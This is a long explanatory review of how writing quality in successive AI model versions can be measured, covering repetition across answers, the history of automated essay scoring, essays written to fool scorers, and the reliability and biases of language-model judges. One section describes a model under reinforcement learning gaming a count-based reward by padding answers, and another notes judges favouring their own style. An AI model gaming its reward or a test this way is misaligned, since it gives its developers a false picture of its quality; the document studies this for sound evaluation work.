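The writing could still have a fault even if exposure turns out to explain the complaints. Thezvi, who sided with Brower, thinks that Claude's mannerisms are harmless in small quantities but too repetitive for the amount of use Claude gets. He also mentions a user who was impressed by the first story Claude Fable wrote, then noticed that it kept writing similar ones. Reading the others didn't make the first story worse, but the stories are too similar as a set, and someone who had never used AI could see that by reading them together.

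A collection of texts can get worse even when the individual texts get better. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reports Doshi and Hauser's finding that giving writers ideas from a model improved their stories but made the stories more alike. A judge who scored each story separately would have recorded only the improvement.

Raters may grow irritated with a phrase that recurs across answers. If a tester scores each answer separately, this counts as a change in the raters, because no answer has changed, but if the tester scores a set of answers together, the repetition is part of the text being scored. Users read many answers, so a tester should measure both single answers and sets.

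Suppose the old version uses a phrase in 2% of its answers and the new one in 20%. Someone who judges a single answer from the new version has an 80% chance of not seeing the phrase. In a set of ten answers, at least two contain the phrase about 2% of the time with the old version and 62% with the new one. A tester can therefore give readers sets of ten answers to different prompts, all from the same version, and ask for one rating of each set. Other readers would rate the same answers one at a time.

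If people who have hardly used AI rate the versions equally on single answers but prefer the old version's answers in sets of ten, the new version has become worse, and no long-term change in expectations is needed to explain their preference. If they rate the versions equally on both single answers and sets, and only heavy users object to the new version, exposure to AI probably matters more. But a set of ten may be too small to reveal a habit that appears in one answer in a hundred.

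Variety alone doesn't make a collection good. Every's *I Tried the AI Model Built to Fix AI Writing* (2026) compares raw AI prose to a cover band that plays every song in the same arrangement and tires the audience by the fourth. Its reviewer then tried a model a new laboratory had trained to avoid this sameness, and found the prose less predictable but not necessarily better. Readers should therefore rate a collection's quality as well as its repetitiveness.

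It also matters whose answers are in the set. A user may be tired of Claude's phrases partly because colleagues and strangers use Claude too. This irritation can grow as a model becomes more popular, even if its writing stays the same, so it isn't a quality regression, though the company may still want to address it. A new version with unfamiliar mannerisms may also seem fresher at launch than the old one only because readers haven't had time to tire of it.

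## Countable text features and the disputes over automated essay scoring

Anyone can count how often a phrase appears, even if readers disagree about whether it is tiresome. Counting takes little effort and its standard doesn't change, so a tester could apply the same count to every version of a model. It is harder to establish whether a count measures quality, and testing organisations have argued about this since the 1960s, when a psychologist first used a computer to score school essays.

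### Page's trins and proxes

Ellis Page started Project Essay Grade at the University of Connecticut in December 1964. He used the word *trin*, short for intrinsic, for a quality that a human judge cares about, such as apt word choice. He used *prox* for something a computer could count to approximate a trin, such as the share of words missing from a list of common ones. People now usually call a prox a *proxy feature*.

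Page, in *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*, describes his first trial. At least four teachers independently judged 272 essays by pupils in grades 8 to 12. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and a program counted 30 features. Page then used multiple regression (the statistical technique) to find the weights that best predicted the teachers' marks. Some of the features were much more useful than others:

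| Feature | Correlation with teachers' marks |
|---|---|
| Variation in word length | .53 |
| Average word length | .51 |
| Number of commas | .34 |
| Length of essay | .32 |
| Average sentence length | .04 |
| Spelling errors | −.21 |
| Apostrophes | −.23 |
| Common words | −.48 |

Together, the 30 features correlated with the marks at .71 and accounted for about half of the variation. Page also calculated the features' weights from 138 essays and used them to grade 138 others. He printed the correlations among five judges, four teachers and the program, without saying which judge was the program. The correlations ranged from .44 to .61, and readers can't identify the program from the table.

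The counts predict marks because pupils who write well also tend to use longer and rarer words, and perhaps fewer contractions, but deleting the apostrophes from an essay wouldn't improve it. Most of the program's counts didn't depend on word order, so shuffling the words within each sentence wouldn't have changed them.

Critics told Page that a computer might grade spelling but could never judge originality. He had 32 English teachers mark 256 essays for five traits, with eight teachers reading each essay. After corrections for chance and for the teachers' inconsistency, the same 30 counts predicted the marks for creativity with a correlation of .78 and those for mechanics with a correlation of only .69. Page concluded that it was human judges who had trouble with creativity. It seems more likely that the teachers' marks for creativity partly followed their general impression of the essay,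 since none of the counts has much to do with originality, and a program that learns from marks with this halo effect will reproduce it.

Donald Marcotte, a colleague of Page's, found that the phrases usually listed as clichés were largely irrelevant to the teachers' judgments. Anyone who uses such a list to measure AI prose should first check that readers mark writing down for using those phrases.

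Page then put the project aside because pupils wrote by hand and the personal computer didn't exist. "The technology was not there", he told Education Week in 1995. By then he had revived the project, because schools had computers and large tests were adding more essays.

### How e-rater turns counts into a score

ETS began using its own program, e-rater, in 1999. The first version drew on more than 60 features and let a statistical procedure choose among them, so a feature could matter for one essay question and not for another. Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, describe a simpler version with ten features:

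- the rates of errors in grammar, usage, mechanics and style
- organization, or how closely the essay follows a five-paragraph plan with an introduction, three supported points and a conclusion
- development, or the average length of those parts
- how rare the words are, and how long
- two measures of how closely the essay's vocabulary resembles that of essays with high or low marks

The program puts each feature on a common scale, on which 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above average. With z for these values and w for the weights, the score is

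**score = a + b × (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₀z₁₀)**

where a and b give the scores the same average and spread as a human rater's. Organization and development had the largest weights, with organization alone accounting for about a quarter of the total.

The counts measure less than the feature names suggest. An essay can be longer because the writer developed an idea or because the writer padded it. Length also affects the error rates, because the program adds one to the number of errors before dividing by the number of words. An error-free essay of 400 words therefore gets a better rate than an error-free essay of 100 words.

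The weights can come from expert judgment instead of statistics. *Toward More Substantively Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring* (Ben-Simon and Bennett, 2007) compared statistical weights with weights chosen by two committees of writing experts. Attali and Burstein found that a single fixed set of weights agreed with human raters about as well as weights fitted to each test. A testing organisation can therefore choose weights it can defend, though the program still counts the same features.

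Attali and Burstein pointed out that a program that considers only the length of an essay can agree with human raters almost as well as the raters agree with each other. "Clearly, such a system is not valid," they wrote. Because agreement is limited evidence of validity, they looked at almost 2,000 pupils who had each written two essays on different topics. E-rater's scores for the two essays correlated at .59, compared with .58 for the average of two human raters.

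E-rater measures something stable about pupils, but that need not be writing quality, because surface features of a pupil's essays are also fairly stable. In Page's data, the lengths of two essays written by the same pupil about a month apart correlated at .55, and their average word lengths correlated at .62.

### Essays written to fool the program

Page and a colleague, Nancy Petersen, later listed the main objections to automated scoring. One was that it works only on essays written in good faith, because a playful or hostile student could write a bad essay that the computer would score highly.

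ETS tested this itself. In *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Powers, Burstein and colleagues invited people to write essays that e-rater would score higher or lower than they deserved. Two human readers came within a point of each other on 92% of these essays, according to a summary by NCTE, the American association of English teachers. E-rater came within a point of the readers on only 65%. The writers succeeded more often in raising their scores than in lowering them, and an essay that repeated the same paragraphs got a 6, the top mark. Powers and colleagues concluded that e-rater might fail as the only scorer of a high-stakes test.

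Les Perelman, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, created the BABEL Generator, a program that turns one to three words into a grammatical but meaningless essay full of the features that scoring programs reward. His paper *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* reports that four scoring programs gave the generator's essays high scores.

The defenders' first reply was to detect the tricks. *Stumping e-rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014) reports that later versions of e-rater flag the kind of essay that had fooled it, and in 2018 ETS researchers described a warning that identifies BABEL essays. Such flags are useful, but they work best against known tricks. Padding made of relevant, grammatical sentences would be much harder to catch than generated nonsense.

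The other reply was to keep a person involved. ETS used e-rater as a second rater alongside a human on the GMAT, a business-school admission test. *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2014) examined a design for the GRE that uses e-rater's score only to check the human one. In both designs a person reads the essay and can catch a meaningless one, which suits an examination board but doesn't help a tester who wants to replace readers with a count.

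Honest writers can also adapt to what a program counts. NCTE's *Machine Scoring Fails the Test* objects that some programs judge vocabulary partly by word length, and the development of ideas by the number and length of sentences in a paragraph. It argues that such scoring pushes teachers to teach what matters least. The counts would then become less informative, even though pupils taught this way would be trying to write well.

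### Parity with human raters

The best-known claim that programs can score writing as well as people came from Mark Shermis and Ben Hamner in 2012. They compared nine programs with human raters on more than 22,000 short pieces by American pupils, divided into eight sets, and reported that the programs were about as accurate. Newspapers presented the result as a victory for the programs.

Perelman's critique, published the next year, made three good points. Half of the sets consisted of single-paragraph answers about a reading passage, and human raters hadn't marked these for writing quality. Shermis and Hamner ran no significance tests. They also measured human agreement by comparing one rater with another, but compared the programs with a final score that combined both raters' scores.

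A combined score contains less random error than a single rater's score, so other scores tend to correlate with it more strongly. Suppose any two raters correlate at .60. An equally good third rater would correlate with the average of the first two at .60 / √((1 + .60)/2), or .67. A program only as good as one human rater could therefore appear to beat human raters by .07. The final score wasn't always an average, so the size of the advantage varied, and Perelman found that the advantage favoured the programs in half of the sets.

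Perelman's broader objection would hold even if the comparison were perfect. In *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, he argues that reproducing human scores isn't enough to justify automated scoring, and cites Attali and Burstein's own remark about length.

Governments have reached different conclusions about automated scoring. Australia's testing agency planned to use programs to mark the writing part of NAPLAN, the national school test. In the agency's own study, four programs had marked about 1,000 persuasive essays as consistently as people did. Teachers' unions opposed the plan, and one commissioned a report from Perelman. By early 2018, education ministers had dropped the plan.

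Since December 2023, a program has scored most written answers on Texas's school tests, and people rescore about a quarter of them. In that first round, roughly eight in ten answers on one high-school English exam got a zero, compared with about a quarter the previous spring, when people did all the scoring. State officials denied that the program was responsible and pointed out that many of the pupils were retaking the exam. They may well be right, but the scoring method and the pupils changed at the same time, so the totals don't show how much each change contributed. Having people rescore a random sample of the December answers would show how much of the rise in zeros came from the program.

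### What defenders ask of a program

Defenders of automated scoring also point out that human scoring is a weak standard of comparison. ETS notes that programs could solve some of the obvious problems with human scoring, such as drift. But it concedes that researchers know little about what goes on in a rater's mind, which could undermine confidence in programs built to imitate raters.

In 2012, David Williamson and two colleagues at ETS proposed criteria for deciding when a program is fit for use:

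- Its scores should correlate with human scores at .70 or more, and reach .70 on a measure of agreement that penalises large differences most.
- Its agreement with people should be no more than .10 below people's agreement with each other.
- Its average score should be within .15 standard deviations of the human average, and within .10 for each group of test-takers.

They also wanted evidence that the features fit the construct and that the scores relate sensibly to other measures of writing. These demands are reasonable, and the one about groups is the most useful for comparing model versions. If a tester treats each version as a group, the program has to score both with the same leniency.

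A program can improve reliability and still fail this requirement badly. In *Using generalizability theory to investigate the variability and reliability* (Sari and Han, 2022), e-rater and eight trained raters scored 80 essays by Turkish students of English, 40 on each of two topics. Adding e-rater to the human panel made the scores more reliable. But the average human score rose from 3.7 on the first topic to 4.0 on the second, while e-rater's rose from 3.0 to 5.7. A coefficient for ranking essays within a topic isn't affected by such a shift.

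Even a program that meets the requirement may not be accurate enough to compare versions. If scores have a standard deviation of one point, the program could overrate the old version by 0.1 points and underrate the new one by 0.1. It would then show a false drop of 0.2 points, as large as the real drop in the earlier rescoring example.

### When the writer is a model in training

Few pupils know what a scoring program counts, and most have other reasons to write well. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, trains a language model only to increase its reward. If the reward includes a count of some text feature, or something that rises with that count, training will raise the count whether or not the writing improves.

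Suppose readers score the old version's answers, and answers with 100 more words tend to score 0.5 points higher because they explain more. A program that has learned this pattern predicts the readers' scores fairly well. The company then uses the program as a reward, and the new version adds 200 words of padding to every answer. The program's scores rise by one point, but readers may give lower scores because they have to get through the padding.

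The program's accuracy on the old answers did not predict this. Agreement on ordinary texts shows that a feature and a quality occur together in those texts, but training can change one without the other, even if nobody cheats. For example, Arena's voters tended to prefer longer answers, so a company that trains on such votes may lengthen its model's answers without deciding to.

A count can still accurately describe how the text has changed. Three recent studies counted features in the output of different models, and they vary in how far they connect those features with quality.

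### Less varied grammar in news stories

Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, gave older and newer models the headline and first three words of a *New York Times* article and had them write the opening paragraph. The older models were base models released before October 2023, while the newer ones, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, had been post-trained. A program analysed each sentence with a detailed formal grammar of English and recorded its constructions and the grammatical type of each word.

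To measure variety, they used the Shannon index, which ecologists apply to species:

**H = −Σ p ln p**

where p is the share of each construction. If a text uses four constructions equally often, H is 1.39. If one construction makes up 85% and the others 5% each, H falls to 0.59.

The journalists used the most varied constructions, and this variety hardly changed between 2023 and 2025. The newer models used less varied constructions and word types than the older ones, and wrote longer sentences. About a third of the journalists' sentences had 15 words or fewer (counting punctuation marks as words), compared with 1 to 4% of the newer models' sentences.

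These counts show that one set of texts is more uniform than another, but not that models got worse over time, because the newer models also differed in post-training and received a different prompt, which asked for a paragraph of two or three sentences. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024), the source of the earlier figures on participial clauses, offers a better comparison because it includes base and post-trained versions of the same Llama 3 models. Only the post-trained versions departed far from human rates, so post-training probably explains much of the difference that Gude and colleagues found.

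Neither study asked readers to rate the texts, and variety is a doubtful substitute for their ratings. The older models used more varied word types than the *New York Times* journalists did, yet they probably didn't write better news. GPT-4o included very few quotations, which made its paragraphs less like journalism. But it was given only a headline and three words, so almost any quotation would have been invented, and leaving quotations out may have been an improvement.

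### More unsupported qualifications

A study of scientific prose comes closer to measuring a fault. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, took 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that predate ChatGPT and had 12 models rewrite them. They counted sentences that restrict or question a claim without support in the paragraph the model was given, such as a warning that the results "do not by themselves establish" something. The rates per 100 words for two versions of GPT were as follows:

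| Request | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Polish the paragraph | .04 | .03 |
| Make it hold up under peer review | .29 | .94 |
| The same, without adding results, numbers or citations | .25 | .72 |
| The third request again, in a later run | .20 | .77 |

The original paragraphs had a rate of .04. This is a good comparison of versions because both models received the same paragraphs and requests and used high reasoning effort. The increase is large and appeared again in the repeat run. Neither version added qualifications when asked only to polish, so a test that used only that request would have missed the change.

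A language model counted the unsupported qualifications. In a check with planted sentences, it recognised 97% of such qualifications and wrongly flagged 6% of the other sentences, so its mistakes are unlikely to explain a threefold rise.

The count doesn't show whether a qualification is useful, because the model saw only one paragraph and the evidence may be elsewhere in the paper. Two doctoral students checked 60 of the qualifications, most of them by GPT-6 Astra, against the full papers. Both judged 36 to be redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong. GPT-6 Astra also retracted some of the authors' claims. Both students considered 18 changes to be retractions, and they agreed that 13 of these were warranted and one was unnecessary. A lower count is therefore not always better, since a version that left every exaggerated claim unchanged would score zero.

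Liao and colleagues also asked readers. Four doctoral students rated paragraphs that GPT-6 Astra had either polished or revised to address a reviewer's likely concerns. On a scale from 1 to 7, ease of reading was 5.75 for the polished paragraphs and 5.05 for the revised ones, and the effort of reading rose from 2.55 to 3.60. The readers answered every comprehension question correctly in both cases. (Language models acting as reviewers preferred the revised paragraphs.)

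This is more than the other studies offer, but it compares one model's responses to two requests. Nobody has yet shown that GPT-6 Astra's paragraphs are harder to read than GPT-5.5's. A direct comparison of the two versions, with more than four readers, would test that.

### More predictable one-word answers

Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, tested whether models have become more alike. He asked 105 models for one-word answers to 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the answers to "Name a tree". In an older survey, 31% of people named oak first.

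Parikh scored each answer by its surprisal, which is −log₂ of its share among the other models' answers (with a small adjustment for answers no other model gave). An answer that makes up half of the other models' answers scores 1 bit, and one that makes up an eighth scores 3 bits. The score measures how unusual a model's answers are compared with other models', not how varied they are. A model that named gouda every time would score high for cheese even though its answers never varied.

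Across 58 models from six major developers, surprisal tended to fall with each release, with a correlation of −.27 (p = .042). But the release order mixes large and small models. Google's series, for example, starts with Gemini 2.5 Pro and later includes several smaller Flash models. If small models give more conventional answers, a series that adds them later will seem to decline even if each model matches its predecessor of the same size. When Parikh compared only models of similar size, the correlation weakened to −.12 (p = .42), which could easily be chance.

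The average also hides differences between companies. The decline persisted in the GPT and Grok series, but Claude's larger models moved towards less common answers. Without Claude, the correlation within size tiers was −.40. Parikh decided to exclude Claude after seeing the results, so rightly treats that figure as exploratory.

Surprisal also depends on a model's settings. For 25 models whose reasoning can be switched off, average surprisal was 1.54 bits with the default setting and 2.10 bits without reasoning. A company could make its model's answers more conventional by turning reasoning on by default, without changing the model.

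The results are solid evidence about one-word answers, but Parikh says they don't extend to tone or style. "Oak" is a good answer, and nobody has tested whether models that give it also write duller paragraphs. Mistakes can also produce a high score. Phi-4, the most unusual model, answered "barometer" when asked for a type of weather.

A company could also easily raise the score by training its model to name rarer trees and cheeses, and the model's essays might not change at all. Parikh predicts that models released after his study will give more varied answers than the earlier trend suggests. If they do, a tester will have to look at longer texts to find out whether anything else has changed.

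### Connecting a count with quality

A tester can check whether a feature matters by editing it out of some answers and having readers score the original and edited answers without knowing which is which. Suppose that removing a closing slogan raises an answer's score by 0.4 points on average. If 10% of the old version's answers end with a slogan and 60% of the new version's do, the slogans should lower the new version's average score by about 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2 points, relative to the old version's. This estimate assumes that a slogan lowers the score equally in every answer and that the edits remove no useful content.

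Such an estimate covers only the feature the tester edited. The new version may have other faults, or improvements that make up for the slogans. To score the whole text, a tester can fit a formula that predicts readers' scores for the old version's answers from countable features, as Page did with essays, and then have readers score a sample of the new version's answers. If the formula predicts an average of 7.0 for that sample and the readers give 6.5, either the readers noticed something the formula doesn't count, or one of the features it counts no longer predicts scores as it did.

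Counts are most useful for deciding what readers should look at. A program can search 100,000 answers for habits that have become more common, including rare ones that a panel reading 200 answers would probably miss. The company should keep those counts out of the training rewards, because a model that loses points for using certain slogans may learn to use other slogans instead.

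## Language models as judges of writing

A program that counts slogans can't assess whether a slogan suits the text. A language model can process the whole answer along with an instruction such as "score this email for clarity", so evaluators now often use one as a rater, called a *judge model*. Older scoring programs combined a fixed list of features with known weights. A judge model needs no such list, but testers can't look up what its scores depend on and have to find out by experiment.

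### Setting up a judge

An evaluator gives the model a prompt that contains the task, the text and usually a rubric. The model replies with a score or, if the prompt contains two texts, a choice between them. In *LLM Review* (2026), for example, GPT-4o scored science-fiction stories from 0 to 5 on five aspects, such as character depth and speculative logic. It scored each story three times, and the researchers averaged the scores because a model can give the same text different scores on different runs.

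*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge as the model together with the rubric, the prompt format, the settings, the program that extracts the verdict from the reply, and the system that serves the model. If any of these changes, the paper treats the result as a new judge. In one of its tests, a model put formatting marks around 211 of its 612 replies. The extracting program rejected those replies, so the test couldn't show how well the model judged.

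Language model judges are popular mainly because they are cheap. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, paid about $78 to have two models score 2,000 answers on five qualities, and estimated that human raters would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. Collecting so many scores can make the random error in a comparison of two versions very small, leaving the judge's consistent errors as the main concern.

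### Twelve judges on the same essays

The largest of these errors may be severity. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models from four developers score 2,377 student essays, at least three times each. There were 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam. The other 1,400 were English essays from a public collection, each already scored by two trained raters. Sunkavalli set the hypotheses and analysis rules before collecting the data. The study took about 110,000 model requests and cost around $460.

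The Brazilian exam uses a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient judge, Llama 3.3, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 below. Yet all 12 judges' scores correlated with the human scores at between .47 and .56. Subtracting 189 points from every score doesn't change a correlation, so readers can't tell from a correlation alone how harsh a judge is.

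The human scores came from websites that mark practice essays, and nothing is known about the individual raters. The spread among the model judges is therefore more trustworthy than the claim that most were too harsh. On the English essays, the two trained raters' averages differed by no more than 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages spanned 15 to 33% of it. The standard deviation of the judges' severity was also 8 to 15 times that of the human pair, so the wider range was not due only to comparing eleven judges with two people.

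For the Portuguese essays, Sunkavalli also calculated variance components:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays on the same prompt | 56.7% |
| Differences between prompts | 3.5% |
| Judge severity | 16.7% |
| Judge by essay | 14.3% |
| Judge by prompt | 1.0% |
| Repeated runs of one judge on one essay | 7.8% |

If one judge scores both versions of a language model, its general severity doesn't affect the comparison. Compared with other judges, though, it is harsher on some texts than on others, and rerunning it doesn't remove those differences. By these figures, a single run of one judge has a generalizability coefficient of .72 for ranking essays as other judges would. Unlimited runs of that judge raise the coefficient only to .80, while one run from each of four judges raises it to .91. As in Kishore's simulation, these figures count any bias that the judges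 share as a real difference between texts. The study also can't show how much judges differ in scoring one model version above another, because students wrote all the texts.

### Predictions that failed

Sunkavalli expected correcting for severity to change which judges agreed best with people. After the correction, 16 pairs of judges swapped ranks, but none of the swaps was larger than chance could explain. This is weak evidence against a real change, because the test could detect only swaps larger than about .11 on a measure of agreement where all 12 judges scored between .18 and .38.

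Another prediction was that a judge's average over three runs would come closer to one trained rater's score than a second trained rater's score does. The best judge did so on only one of the four sets of English essays. Most of the judges were already highly consistent from run to run, each repeating its own errors, so more runs would not have solved the problem.

It is unclear whether language model judges are more prone to the halo effect than trained human raters. They seemed to be in a first comparison, by just enough to meet the standard set in advance, but the judges had scored Portuguese essays and the people English ones. When Sunkavalli had the judges score the same English essays on the same traits as the two human raters, no judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected rater.

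Updating a judge can change its agreement with people as well as its severity. Agreement changed detectably in four of the five updates that Sunkavalli examined. The prediction most relevant to model versions had been that severity would change but agreement would not, in which case a tester who monitored only agreement would miss the change.

### When the judge itself gets a new version

Severity changed in all five, by more than chance would explain:

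| Old judge | New judge | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

If an examination board graded essays with Sonnet 4.5 one year and Sonnet 4.6 the next, equally good essays would score 133 points lower in the second year, about three-quarters of the standard deviation of the human scores. On a scale from 1 to 5, the same shift would be 0.53 points, slightly more than the drop from 4.2 to 3.7 in the earlier rescoring example. A company that updates its judge along with its model could therefore report a serious regression when the prose is no worse, or conceal a real one.

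The shifts followed no pattern that a tester could correct for in advance. Sonnet became more lenient at one update and much harsher at the next. All the judges ran on one company's servers, so some of the change may have come from the serving system rather than the models. The provider also cut off access to Sonnet 4 during the study, so it never scored the English essays. A tester who had relied on Sonnet 4 could no longer have scored new texts by the same standard.

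Newer models are not reliably better judges. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had successive versions of several models grade how relevant passages were to search queries. With one set of instructions, switching from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini cut the share of grades that exactly matched the human ones from 55.8% to 35.6%. With another set, the same switch raised it from 39.0% to 45.1%. Relevance is not the same as writing quality, but these results are a reason not to assume that old judging instructions will still work with a new judge.

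### Remedies and their limits

Sunkavalli also tested some remedies, though only after seeing the main results. The simplest is to have the old and new judges score the same saved essays and compare the averages. The difference between two versions' scores for one essay had a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points, so the average difference over 20 essays has a standard error of about 10 to 23 points. Twenty essays were enough to detect each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift between the Opus versions took about 100 essays.

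This check requires no human scores, but it shows only that the judge's scoring has changed. To calibrate the judge against a human standard, the tester has people score some of the essays, measures how far the judge's average is above or below theirs, and adjusts all the judge's scores by that amount. With 100 human-scored essays for each version of Sonnet, the false decline of 133 points shrank to 0.1 on average. The remaining error varied from one set of 100 to another, with a standard deviation of 6.6 points.

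Calibration helped much less with single essays. It reduced the judges' typical error from 191 points to 160, because removing a constant offset does not remove their disagreements about which essays are better. At a pass mark of 600, one harsh judge wrongly failed 56% of all the essays before calibration. Afterwards, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. Matching scores by rank worked worse here than a simple adjustment, apparently because 100 essays were too few. ETS researchers had used this method with about 500 candidates' answers.

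An adjustment that works for one kind of text may not work for another. Llama 3.3 was slightly lenient with the Portuguese essays, but it scored the English ones lower than the human raters did, by an average of 19% of the scale. Rewording the English rubric also considerably changed how the judges ranked by leniency. The judges were especially harsh with the better essays on two of the English sets, but tended to do the opposite on a set of long narratives.

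A tester who compares model versions should therefore have people score answers from both. Suppose the judge scores the old version's answers 0.3 points too low and the new version's 0.5 points too low. If the tester calibrates the judge only on the old version's answers and adds 0.3 to every score, the new version will still seem 0.2 points worse than it is.

### Preferences that have little to do with quality

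A judge should call a tie when it receives two identical texts. Usami and colleagues call any other verdict *dark current*, after the signal that a light sensor gives in total darkness. They tested four models on 102 duplicated answers, with two sets of instructions each. Seven of the eight combinations of model and instructions produced no false preferences, and the other produced two. A fifth model produced none on 485 duplicated answers. An earlier false-preference rate of 67% for the small model Llama 3.1 8B came from combining results for blank and real texts. The model picked a winner in all 80 comparisons of blank texts and in none of the 40 comparisons of real ones.

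Passing this test is a minimum requirement. When Llama 3.1 8B compared answers that met the same requirements in different words, it chose the same position in both orders for 58 of 60 pairs, so it was responding to the order and not the content. Strict instructions can also make a judge call a tie when one answer is better, and such a judge could easily overlook a small regression. In 204 comparisons of a better answer with a worse one, Qwen2.5 called a tie once under neutral instructions and 67 times under strict ones.

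Yang and colleagues note that judges also tend to favour longer texts, even when the extra words add nothing. Arena's voters do too, perhaps sometimes with good reason, so a judge's preference for length isn't necessarily a bias. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge and human raters choose the longer answer in the same pairs. If people choose it 55% of the time and the judge 65%, the judge has a length bias of ten percentage points.

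Evidence that judges favour their own style is mixed. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reviews this research and describes the effect as real but small, varying between models and largely due to style. In one study it cites, judges from four families of models favoured their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points, although no judge scored its own output. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that, when judging feedback on stories, Gemma and Llama favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, while Qwen was biased against its own by 2.8 points. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no detectable self-preference in the three families it tested.

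More capable models aren't necessarily fairer judges. Yang and colleagues had 20 models choose between their own answers and others that two separate models had scored as equally good, and the stronger models were no less biased toward their own. Scoring one quality at a time reduced this bias by 31.5% on average. In Sunkavalli's study, using a separate request for each quality roughly halved the halo effect. Separate requests are therefore a sensible precaution against both self-preference and the halo effect.

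Hiding the models' names does little to stop a judge from favoring its own answers, because it can still respond to their style. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which used medical answers, revealing who had written each answer changed the judges' self-preference by only about 8%. Rewriting both answers in one style works better, and cut self-preference by a third to a half in another study, cited in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*. This method suits a test of medical accuracy but not a test of the prose itself, which the rewriting changes.

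### Reliability figures that describe the texts

To show that a language model judges reliably, testers sometimes cite a coefficient that requires no human scores. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows that such a coefficient may measure a property of the texts rather than of the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 180 short science answers against ten-item checklists. Zhu then calculated KR-20, a standard reliability coefficient that is high when answers that satisfy one item tend to satisfy the others.

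The coefficient was .522 for the judge's marks and .523 for a perfect set of marks, although the judge got 4.7% of the points wrong. In simulations with the same error rate, the coefficient ranged from .01 to .68 depending only on how much the answers differed in quality. A company could therefore get a high coefficient by testing its judge on a mix of excellent and terrible answers, then use that judge to compare two model versions that write almost equally well.

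Zhu recommends reporting a judge's errors against known answers. As a judge, Haiku gave credit for 10.4% of missing points and denied credit for 0.1% of points that were present, so a tester can expect it to overlook some omissions.

Agreement within a panel of model judges can also mislead. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 models with human raters on 1,600 news summaries. A case counted as hard for people or for models if their scores were far from the predictions of a many-facet Rasch model. For coherence, 57% of cases were hard for people but only 35% for the models. For factual consistency, the models had more hard cases than people did. Difficulty for people and difficulty for models were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of .09 across all the qualities. Readers may therefore be divided about an answer's coherence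 even when a panel of model judges agrees.

### How creative-writing benchmarks score

Public benchmarks also use judges to score stories and poems, which have no checklist of correct points. According to LLM Stats' *Creative Writing v3*, each model in EQ-Bench's creative-writing test answers 32 prompts three times. A judge scores the answers against a rubric and also compares them with other models' answers to produce an Elo rating. But 32 prompts is a small sample. With the illustrative variance components used earlier, the choice of prompts alone would give the difference between two versions' scores a standard error of .11 on a 5-point scale.

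A benchmark by Lech Mazur uses far more text. Each model writes 500 stories of 400 to 500 words, and each story must include ten assigned elements, such as a character, an object and a setting. According to Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing*, seven judges originally scored every story on 16 questions, and the benchmark reported an average from 0 to 10. Later editions have judges compare pairs of stories instead. As on Arena, a model's rating can change when its competitors change, so Epoch AI froze its copy at the August 2025 results.

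Hemingway-bench uses human judges instead of language models. Surge AI, which sells human evaluation, had experienced writers make over 5,000 blind comparisons between models' answers. The writers included screenwriters, poets and copyeditors. The prompts asked for writing as varied as emails to a landlord and imitations of 1950s Beat poetry. The writers gave each answer an overall score, rated eight narrower qualities and explained their verdicts, so a company could find out what readers disliked and how much they disliked it.

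### How well judges match readers and writers

Surge AI reports that EQ-Bench's scoring agreed with Surge's expert writers as little as 43% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. That figure is probably the worst of several, and Surge has a commercial interest in showing that automatic judges fail. In one example, a user asked for a short story in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown about leaving high school for college. One model's story had four metaphors in its first five sentences, and the expert reader called it excessive "to the point of parody." The judge favoured the plainer story on the rubric's criterion for avoiding poetic overload, but preferred the metaphor-heavy one on almost every other criterion, including coherence.

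Judges did better on *LitBench*, which tested them on 2,480 pairs of stories from Reddit. The best ready-made judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with human preferences 73% of the time, and models trained for the task reached 78%. But *Beyond Correctness* (2025) used 1,800 pairs of creative texts matched for length, factual accuracy and general correctness, and judges agreed with human preferences only 53.9% of the time. The tests differ in several ways that could explain the gap, but it is consistent with judges getting much of their accuracy from length and obvious errors. Those cues may not help in comparing two polished answers from successive versions of a model. These judges are at least a year old, and newer ones may do better.

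Human experts often disagree when they judge writing, so a model judge that often disagrees with one expert may be doing no worse than a second expert would. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) collects figures on agreement between experts. Experts who marked stories as passing or failing a set of craft tests agreed at .44 for voice, about .40 for originality and .27 for coherence, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

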